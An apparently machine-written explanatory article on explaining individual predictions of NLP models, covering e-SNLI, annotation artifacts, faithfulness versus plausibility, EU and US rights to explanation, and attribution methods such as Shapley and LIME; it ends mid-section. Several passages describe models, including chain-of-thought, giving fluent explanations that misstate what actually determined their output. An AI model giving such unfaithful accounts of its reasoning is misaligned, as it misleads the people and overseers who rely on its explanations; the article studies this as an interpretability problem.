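# Explaining individual predictions of deep NLP models, and the cost of human-written explanations

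## What it means to explain one prediction

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of getting computers to handle human language, in tasks such as translating it, answering questions about it, and sorting it into categories. Most NLP systems are now deep neural networks, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such a network can label a text accurately without showing its user why it produced that label. Research on explaining individual predictions tries to supply the reasons. One line of this research trains the network to write its explanation in ordinary sentences. This training required examples written by people, at first in very large numbers.

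The largest early collection is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), in which crowdworkers explained the labels of about 570,000 pairs of sentences. The task, natural language inference (NLI), is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is neutral. In one example from the paper, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick," the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed," and the label is contradiction.

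The sentences and labels come from an older dataset, SNLI, for which people were shown photo captions and asked to write new sentences that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false of the same photo. An annotator is anyone who labels or explains examples for a dataset, whether a crowdworker, a student or an expert. The gold label is the one the dataset treats as correct, and a gold explanation is a human-written explanation treated the same way. Annotators can still disagree with a gold label. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected five judgements for each pair they double-checked and took as gold any label that at least three annotators chose. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority. One pair on Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* page describes a smiling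 woman in costume holding an umbrella, and its hypothesis describes her as a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three annotators labelled the pair neutral, one entailment and one contradiction.

### From words to a label

The network that Camburu and colleagues built on is small by present standards, which makes its steps easy to follow. Each word first becomes a list of numbers. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, who adapted the same network, used 300 numbers per word, from a ready-made table in which words with similar uses have similar numbers. The network then runs through each sentence in both directions and condenses it into a single list of 4,096 numbers. Call the list for the premise u and the list for the hypothesis v. The network sets four lists side by side,

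f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v],

where |u − v| is the size of the difference at each position and u ⊙ v is the product at each position. A final stack of layers turns f into three probabilities, one for each label, and the highest is the prediction.

Each step depends on the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. The network learns these weights during training. It labels examples, a formula measures how far its probabilities were from the gold labels, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The Stanford page lists 40 million weights for this type of network, not counting the word table. The network labels about 84% of SNLI's test pairs correctly. Today's language models have a different design and billions of weights, but they still turn text into numbers, pass those numbers through many layers of learned weights and output probabilities.

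Anyone with a copy of the network can print all 40 million weights, but no single weight represents the fact that holding a stick takes a hand. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, attributes the difficulty to depth, because networks succeed by stacking a very large number of non-linear functions, and nobody has a general way to describe such a stack in words. Examining individual neurons, the units inside each layer, helps only to a limited extent. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that single neurons respond to several kinds of feature at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) summarises the leading hypothesis, which is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by spreading each feature over overlapping groups of neurons. So a neuron that is active on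 the stick pair may also be active on unrelated sentences.

Researchers have made progress on untangling these overlaps, and by mid-2024 they could extract recognisable features from models with billions of weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it. People specify how a model learns, but they then have to find out what it has learned.

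### One prediction, or the model in general

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two questions researchers have asked about networks: why a model made one particular decision, and how it solves a whole class of problems. An answer to the first is a prediction-level, or local, explanation. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines it as an account of how the model arrives at its output for a specific input, and contrasts it with a global explanation of how the model works overall.

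Neither kind of explanation substitutes for the other. Suppose a network tends to treat negative words in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction. It may not have done so for the adult with the stick, where it might instead have matched "holds" against "empty-handed". Camburu's thesis discusses getting from the general to the particular by training a simple, readable model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the whole network and then looking up the tree's reason for a given case. But a readable model is unlikely to capture every irregularity of the network, so its reason for one case may be wrong even if the imitation is good on average.

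### Three formats

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human explanations and sorts them into highlights, free-text explanations and structured explanations. An annotator can produce all three for the stick pair.

A highlight, also called an extractive rationale, consists of words or passages marked in the input. The obvious choice here is to mark "holds a stick" in the premise and "empty-handed" in the hypothesis. The e-SNLI annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence of a contradiction. Wiegreffe and Marasović want a highlight to be short and sufficient, meaning that the marked words alone should support the label. This one arguably passes, but the reader has to work out how the two phrases are related. Highlights fail for neutral pairs. In another e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a woman standing behind a child in a swing, and the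 hypothesis is about a mother and her daughter. The label is neutral because the premise doesn't establish that the two are related, and an annotator cannot mark a statement that is missing.

A free-text explanation is written in ordinary sentences and may use knowledge absent from the input. The annotator wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The highlight leaves out this link between sticks and hands, which is common knowledge but appears in neither sentence.

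A structured explanation is still in words but has to follow a fixed form. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) presents SpanEx, a dataset built partly on SNLI. Its annotators connect a phrase in one sentence to a phrase in the other and label the relation as synonym, antonym or hypernym (a broader term). Under that scheme, "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" would be antonyms, "an adult" would match "an adult", and "walking away" would have no match. An explanation of a contradiction must contain at least one antonym link, so a program can reject an explanation that lacks the form its label requires. Other datasets use chains of facts. For this pair, the chain might be that holding a stick takes a hand, that a person with something in hand is not empty-handed, and that the hypothesis is therefore false.

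The explanations above all came from people who already knew the gold label. Explaining a model's own prediction requires other methods. An attribution method scores each part of the input for its influence on the output, for instance by deleting "stick" and measuring how far the probability of contradiction falls. The top-scoring words then form a highlight. A self-rationalising model produces both an answer and a free-text explanation of it. Camburu and colleagues built one by adding a sentence-writing component to their network and training it on the e-SNLI explanations. With current language models, a prompt can be enough. In one experiment, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) shows a model a few e-SNLI examples and then asks it for an explanation and a judgement on a new pair.

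Chain-of-thought is reasoning text that a language model generates before its answer and can use to produce that answer. People often treat this text as the model's explanation of the answer, but it may omit the factors that determined the answer.

### Convincing people and being true of the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticize researchers for conflating two properties of explanations. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation as a justification of the answer. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reports what determined the model's output. The way people write hypotheses makes it easy for an explanation to have one property without the other, as the stick pair shows.

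Annotators who need to write a false sentence about a photo quickly tend to rely on a few tricks, such as using the word "nobody" or saying that the people in the photo are asleep. The words then reveal the label. Poliak and colleagues counted such words in SNLI and found "empty" among the top ten for contradiction. It appeared in 28 hypotheses, 93% of which were labeled contradiction. A counting program treats "empty-handed" as a separate word, but it could plausibly signal contradiction too. Given only the hypothesis, their network chose the right label for 69% of test pairs, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

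This matters because networks that see both sentences seem to use the clues too. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) split the test pairs into easy ones, which a simple classifier could label correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it could not. The best of the three full models tested was right on 93.4% of the easy pairs and 72.7% of the hard ones. It did far better than guessing on the hard pairs, so it was doing more than spotting telltale words, but a good part of its success came on pairs where such words were available.

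The problem has persisted since those models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" still at the top of the list for contradiction. The problem also remains when language models write the examples. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three language models the instructions that the SNLI crowdworkers had received. Classifiers that were never given the premise scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting examples, compared with 72% on the human-written version.

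Suppose a self-rationalising model labels the stick pair a contradiction purely because of "empty-handed", and then writes that holding a stick means using one's hands. This explanation misstates the model's reason, though most readers would accept it because it is correct about sticks and justifies the label. If the premise were instead about an adult who is carrying nothing, the model would still answer contradiction, but a reader who had believed the explanation would expect some other label. An explanation's simulatability is how much it helps an observer predict what the model will do on other inputs, and here the explanation would lead the observer to a wrong prediction.

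In the reverse case, only "empty-handed" is highlighted, which is perfectly faithful to this imagined model. Most people would find it a poor justification, since a contradiction requires two sentences, but a developer looking for the fault would much prefer it to the fluent sentence about hands.

A model can mention the stick in its explanation without having used it to choose the label. Camburu and colleagues found that a network given only the hypothesis got 66 of the first 100 test labels right, but a similar network trained to write explanations managed the equivalent of only 6.83 correct ones, counting partial credit. Telltale words in the hypothesis are a much poorer guide to explanations than to labels, so a model that writes good explanations presumably uses the premise. This doesn't show that the premise influenced the label. In their joint model, the classifier and the sentence-writing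 component start from the same list of numbers f, but they may use different parts of it. The writing component also starts from the label that the classifier has already picked, so its explanation is a justification for the classifier's decision.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible even when the answer is wrong. A model could label the stick pair neutral and give as its reason that the adult might put the stick down before leaving, and many readers would accept that explanation.

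Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore measures only its plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, for example by changing the input and watching the output. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be completely faithful, because compressing the computation loses some of it, and they prefer to rate faithfulness by degree rather than as pass or fail. Unfaithful explanations are harder to notice when they are well written. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that work on large language models has favoured explanations that sound right over ones that are accurate, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)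 still considers measuring faithfulness an open problem, with different tests giving different results.

What an explanation should contain depends on who wants it and why, so that question comes before the choice of method. Attribution methods try to extract the reasons for a prediction from a trained network. Where highlighting parts of the input explained too little, researchers trained models to write explanations along with their answers. This required human-written examples, which were expensive to collect, so researchers also tried using far fewer. The resulting explanations still have to be tested for whether they accurately describe how the model reached its prediction and, separately, whether they help the people who read them.

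## Who is owed a reason, and what the reason must contain

A person is owed an explanation when a model's output decides something about them, but nobody is owed one for why a network labelled the stick pair a contradiction. Suppose a hospital uses a text model to screen job applications, and the model rejects a nurse. It may have misread the date on her licence and treated it as expired. It may have lowered her score for a two-year gap in employment, when she was caring for a parent. Or it may have penalised her for belonging to a women's professional association, because it was trained on past hiring decisions that favoured men.

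Her options depend on which of these happened. If the licence date was wrong, she can correct it by sending a copy of the licence. If the gap counted against her, she can't correct it, because it is real, but she can argue that it has no bearing on her competence. If the association counted against her, she may have a discrimination claim, and someone at the hospital or the software company should answer for it. She can't tell which of these to pursue from a bare rejection, or from a letter listing the hospital's criteria as qualifications, experience and continuity of employment, since she would get the same letter in every case.

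The accountability argument for explaining individual predictions is that people need to know what decided their case before they can correct the facts behind the decision, dispute its grounds or hold someone responsible. Whoever made the decision therefore owes them the reason. It has to be the real reason, because a false one can be worse than none. Suppose a hospital turns down a nurse because of a wrong licence date but tells her the cause was a gap in her work history. She will spend her appeal defending her two years at home while the wrong date stays on file.

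The argument assumes that someone with the power to change the decision will listen. It also allows the hospital to avoid explaining the model by having a recruiter read the application afresh and give their own reasons. Replacing the model's decision with a human one is honest, but a hospital that did so for every rejection would save little by using a model.

### What developers want from explanations

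Camburu separates the justification owed to patients and clients from the developer's wish to diagnose and improve a system. To illustrate the need for diagnosis, she cites neural networks that were far better than older methods at predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. In the training data, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and treated them faster and more attentively. A model that learned this pattern could have advised doctors to give less care to the patients at highest risk.

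A developer looking for such a fault can read hundreds of explanations, and the pattern will probably show even if some of them are wrong. The developer can also rerun the model to check a suspicion, and doesn't mind if the explanation is a table of numbers. The nurse has only one explanation and no access to the model, so an error rate that a developer would tolerate could lose her the job.

Doctors and judges who use a model's predictions are in between. To know when to rely on the model, they need some knowledge of its general strengths and weaknesses, as well as the reasons for its prediction in the case in front of them.

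### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply where a contract requires the automated decision, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human step in, state her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions an explanation of the particular decision only in recital 71, part of its preamble, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right.

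The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) rated her a poor credit risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the assessment. D&B objected that the method was a trade secret, and in October 2019 a federal court ruled against it. D&B had said that the score gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about CK. The information it sent her indicated that her credit standing was very good, so it can hardly have described the assessment that led the operator to refuse her.

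CK then had to get the ruling enforced. The Vienna court handling enforcement appointed an expert, who thought D&B should give CK her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert thought D&B should also list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

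The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard. CK can demand a concise, easily understood explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough alone, and the complexity of the system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The judges' reasoning follows the accountability argument that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot make full use of their right to contest it. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must at minimum be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

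The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company worried about trade secrets must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court found an Austrian rule incompatible with the GDPR because it normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

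The Vienna court had also worried that a right to an explanation would be useless if companies could send false ones. The Court of Justice addressed part of this concern by requiring D&B to explain any difference between its actual profiling and the result it reported to CK. But the court did not give CK a way to check for herself whether an explanation is true, and it did not make the expert's list of comparison scores part of the standard. In practice, she depends on an authority or a court to check what the company tells her.

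The phone company made the decision using D&B's score. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score counts as an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. So a scoring company cannot avoid the duty to explain by leaving the final refusal to its client.

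None of this concerned text. The expert's examples of CK's data were her date of birth, address and sex. But the right depends on how a decision is made and how it affects the person, and recital 71 gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision. If nobody at the hospital looks at the model's rejections, the nurse could ask for the same kind of explanation as CK.

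### The AI Act and the moving dates

If a recruiter makes the final decision after seeing the model's output, Article 22 may not apply, because the decision is no longer solely automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on output from one of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

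Among European provisions, the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses most clearly apply to text models. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) lists analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications among those uses. CVs and exam essays are text, and a model that reads them has no ready-made list of factors to report.

It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, which is still the general starting date in the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The amendment didn't change Article 86, but it postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. An applicant who invoked Article 86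 today would have to argue that a system can be high-risk before the classification rules apply, and the timetable doesn't settle that.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that keeps its existing screening tool unchanged could therefore stay outside Article 86 for a long time.

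### Credit denials in the United States

American law has required lenders to give reasons for individual credit decisions since long before deep learning. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), requires a lender who refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Under its adverse-action section, the lender cannot meet this duty by citing internal policies or by telling her that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

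Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", even when the applicant may not see how a factor, such as the age of her car, relates to creditworthiness. If a lender combines a scoring system with human judgement, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

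The CFPB also describes two ways to pick the reasons from a points-based score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose she has 5 points for length of residence and 10 for bank references. If people who just passed average 15 and 30, her larger shortfall is in bank references, by 20 points to 10. If all applicants average 25 and 22, it is in length of residence, by 20 points to 12. The notice could list both of these factors, but with thirty factors and room for about four reasons, the two methods might give her different lists. The CFPB accepts either method. Both are simple attribution methods that work because the system assigns points separately to each factor, which a deep network processing a letter or a CV does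 not do.

A nearly right reason does not satisfy the rules. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains a sample checklist, but ticking the closest item is not enough if the lender used a different factor. A lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) applies the rule to a mortgage applicant without permanent residence who had a strong credit score and sufficient income. The bank refused because it could not determine whether the income would continue. It asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as the reason, and the answer was no. Most readers would have found that reason plausible, but it was not the bank's, and the applicant might have responded by looking for a better-paid job.

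The American standard is weaker than the European one in one respect. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason even though it doesn't tell her whether the period was too short. But she gets the notice faster, because the lender must notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. CK was still trying to enforce her right more than five years after winning in court.

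The CFPB's position on AI has shifted. In 2022 it said that lenders cannot use the complexity, opacity or newness of their technology as an excuse, according to CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022). A year later it warned lenders who use AI not to rely on the sample checklist when it does not reflect their actual reasons. The CFPB withdrew both statements, along with dozens of others, on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows. In its notice, it called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025).

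The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or the official interpretation, so a lender that cannot work out why its model refused someone still cannot write a lawful notice. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the bureau restated its earlier view of complex algorithms in a Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. This may be a mistaken reference to the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which had the same subject and nearly the same number, but the lender's duty is the same either way.

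*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions about customers. They will also have to show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes.

These credit rules developed around lists of factors. They would also cover a lender that used a language model to read an applicant's documents, but for text models they mainly set a standard for the reasons given, and they offer no method for finding the model's reasons.

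### Whether testing would protect people better

In his 2019 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London questions whether explanations deserve this much weight in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They relied on evidence that the drugs were effective. Doctors have also adopted treatments because the theory behind them was convincing, then found that the treatments did not work. London would use each system only for tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable, and he would not give up accuracy for a model that is easier to understand.

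The pneumonia networks look like a counterexample because they scored well despite having learned something dangerous. London could reply that they needed a better test, such as a trial in which doctors followed the model's advice. That seems right for choosing a diagnostic system, but the nurse's complaint is about her own case, not the screening tool's average accuracy. If the tool is right about 95 applicants in 100, it is wrong about five, and she can't tell from the average whether she is one of them.

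In their 2017 paper *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubt that individuals can do much with explanations. They argued partly that the GDPR's wording was too narrow and uncertain to support a right to an explanation, an objection the Court of Justice has since largely answered. Their other objections still stand. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to challenge a decision, so a right that each person must exercise alone may give only an appearance of protection. Many harms also fall on groups, and an explanation given to one person will not reveal them. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties on organisations, such as assessing a system's impact before using it, and in certification by outsiders.

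CK's case supports their point about the burden, since few people would persist as long as she did. She needed a data protection authority and several courts to pursue an explanation about a €10 phone contract, and in 2025 the matter went back to Vienna for a decision.

However, audits and explanations catch different faults. An auditor who compares the rejection rates of men and women may find the bias against the women's association, which the nurse could easily miss because she sees only her own file. But the auditor would almost certainly miss the problem with the nurse's licence date. If a regulator could choose only one of the two, audits would probably protect more people, but nobody would be able to notice individual errors.

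The two also depend on each other legally. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a CFPB rule of April 2026 removes liability under Regulation B for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Such a practice is now unlawful only if the lender uses it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to advantage or disadvantage people. An audit showing unequal results is therefore weaker evidence of a violation, and the reasons behind particular decisions matter more. The article's summary does not list the notice requirement among the main changes.

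### Simpler models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin recommends models that people can understand directly, and rejects building an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. If an explanation matched the model's computation completely, she argues, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. So any simpler account must be wrong in places, and the person reading it can't tell whether it is wrong about their own case.

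Rudin also disputes that opaque models are usually more accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules using age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Anyone can check such a list by hand, and a defendant whose file lists the wrong number of offences can show exactly how the mistake affected the prediction.

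This is a strong argument against what happened to CK, whose data would fit in a table, but it is weaker for text. Rudin's claim about accuracy concerns data whose features already mean something, such as age or income. The meaning of a word in a CV depends more on its context, since "licence" may appear in a sentence about holding one or about losing one. A model simple enough to read would have to ignore much of that context.

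A hospital could still follow part of her advice. A text model could extract a few facts from each CV, such as the licence date and years of experience, and a short list of rules could use them to make the decision. The extraction would remain opaque, but the nurse could check the extracted facts against her CV, and the rules would show exactly why she was rejected. This design doesn't suit tasks such as essay grading, because the quality of an argument can't be reduced to a few facts. For those tasks, the choice is between explaining an opaque model and not using one.

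### Explaining by what would have changed the result

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, first circulated in 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell propose explaining decisions without examining the model's internals. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. They want such a statement to help the person understand the decision, contest it, or get a different result next time.

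To find one, a program searches for altered data x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the person's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data x′, and y′ is the output she wanted. The first term is small when the altered data produce the wanted output. The second term, d, is the distance between the altered and real data, so minimising it keeps the changes small. The program increases the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and her colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, because otherwise £1,000 of income would count as a far bigger change than ten years of age.

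A counterfactual of this kind has two advantages over most explanations. Anyone who can run the model can check it by entering the altered data, and it reveals little about the company's formula. The Court of Justice came close to adopting the idea when it suggested telling CK how much a change in her data would have altered the result.

But a decision usually has many counterfactuals, and the company chooses which to give. The applicant might have got the loan with a higher income, a smaller debt or a different postcode. All three explanations can be true, but only the postcode would make her suspect discrimination. Wachter and her colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, which helps if the company chooses them honestly.

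Choosing which counterfactuals to report is harder for text. If a model labels the stick pair a contradiction purely because of the word "empty-handed", removing that word would change the label. But removing it could also change the label from a model that uses both sentences properly, since an adult with a stick may or may not be walking away. Telling the two models apart requires changing the premise so that the adult holds nothing, and checking whether the label changes. There is also no obvious way to measure how small a change to a text is, because removing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence can preserve it. So counterfactuals can be sufficient for the few facts in a credit file, but for a CV or an essay someone still has to work out which changes are worth reporting.

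### Four requirements

The law and the objections to it together suggest that when a model's output decides something about a person, the explanation must give the reasons actually used, whether or not they are convincing. An applicant may think "age of automobile" is a bad reason for refusing a loan, but if the lender used it, she needs to know so that she can object.

- It must be true of the model, giving the factors that determined this output and not the nearest acceptable ones. This is faithfulness, and both the Court of Justice and the CFPB insist on it with the word "actually".
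- It must be specific to the case. A description of how the system generally works leaves the nurse where the bare rejection did.
- The person who receives it must be able to understand it without technical training, which rules out handing over a formula or a list of weights.
- She must be able to use it to contest the decision, so it has to identify something she can correct, dispute or take to a court or regulator.

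## Extracting reasons from a trained network

When a hospital uses a model to assess a nurse's application, the nurse needs the reasons the model actually used. The hospital can look for them by running the model on altered versions of the application or by inspecting the model's internal values. Attribution methods score the words in the application in one of these two ways. They need no human-written explanations, so they were the natural methods to try first.

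### Scoring two words

Here is an invented example. Someone reviews a film with the words "not bad", and a model outputs the probability that the review is positive. Write v for this probability when the model sees only some of the words:

- v(nothing) = 0.5
- v(not) = 0.4
- v(bad) = 0.1
- v(both) = 0.8

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. It deletes one word from the full text and records how far the probability falls. If N is the full text, the score of word i is

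LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i).

Deleting "not" lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.7. Deleting "bad" lowers it to 0.4, so "bad" scores 0.4.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time and noting how much each word changes the probability when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

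φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of words, and the sum runs over every set S of words other than word i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Two words have two possible orders. If "not" comes first, it changes the probability by −0.1 (from 0.5 to 0.4), and "bad" then adds 0.4. If "bad" comes first, it changes the probability by −0.4, and "not" then adds 0.7. Each word's score is its average change over the two orders, which is 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad". The scores add up to 0.3, the difference in probability between the full review and an empty one.

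Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.7 and "bad" 0.4, while Shapley gives them 0.3 and 0. Both calculations are correct. Leave-one-out measures how the probability changes when each word is removed from the complete review. Shapley also counts what a word does on its own, and "bad" on its own lowers the probability by as much as it raises it after "not". A reader would conclude from the leave-one-out scores that "bad" helped the review, and from the Shapley scores that it made no difference. Neither pair of scores shows that "not" reverses "bad", which is the explanation a person would give.

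LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to the complicated one. It deletes random sets of words, runs the model on what remains, and looks for the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − b − Σ wᵢzᵢ )².

Each z is one version of the text, with zᵢ = 1 if word i is still there and 0 if not. The model's output for that version is f(z), and b is a constant. The factor π(z) makes versions close to the original count for more. The weight wᵢ is the score of word i. In practice, LIME adds a penalty that keeps the weights small.

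Without the penalty, LIME's result for "not bad" depends entirely on π, the weights given to the four versions of the text. If all four have equal weight, LIME gives 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad", the same as Shapley. If the full review has weight 1, each single word ½ and the empty text ¼, it gives 0.43 and 0.13. If the empty text has weight 0, it gives 0.7 and 0.4, the same as leave-one-out. The user or the software's author chooses π.

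Integrated gradients works on the lists of numbers that represent the words. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of these numbers changes slightly. The method starts from a baseline x′, often all zeros, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα.

A word's score is the sum of the scores for its numbers. For the review, let a and b each run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present), and assume the output in between is 0.5 − 0.1a − 0.4b + 0.8ab, which matches all four values above. Integrated gradients then gives 0.3 for a and 0 for b. The plain gradient at the full review gives 0.7 for a and 0.4 for b.

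| Method | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Plain gradient | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| LIME, weights 1, ½ and ¼ | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Shapley values | 0.3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3 | 0 |

### Which method to believe

The differences are larger on real text. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a network that sorted sentences from news articles into four topics with about 91% accuracy. They applied six attribution methods to its predictions on 7,600 test sentences and compared the 11 top-scoring words from each method, about a quarter of an average sentence.

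For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top words matched in both identity and rank. This measure is strict, because one extra word at the top of a list shifts all the others down. But even when the researchers ignored rank, two closely related methods, the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, shared only 61% of their top words. A sentence of 44 words has about 18 trillion subsets, far too many to try, so LIME and the Shapley software SHAP each ran the model on 500 altered versions. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the researchers had checked that using more versions made little difference to the scores.

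The same team interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal differ on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusal.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants in the COMPAS data. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose SHAP 67% of the time it was offered and the gradient multiplied by the input only 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better fitted their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations and would tend to hide the surprising faults that a developer is looking for. Fourteen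 participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had a personal rule for choosing, five had no way to choose, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that attribution methods agree more about it, and lets the developer set how much agreement to aim for. This might make a model easier to analyse, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about what would change the output. The approach also doesn't help with a model that is already trained and in use.

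### What a score can't tell you

If the methods suit different questions, it makes sense to choose the one that suits yours. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP and integrated gradients may be no better than guessing for some common questions.

Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output on the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Researchers often cite these properties as reasons to trust the two methods.

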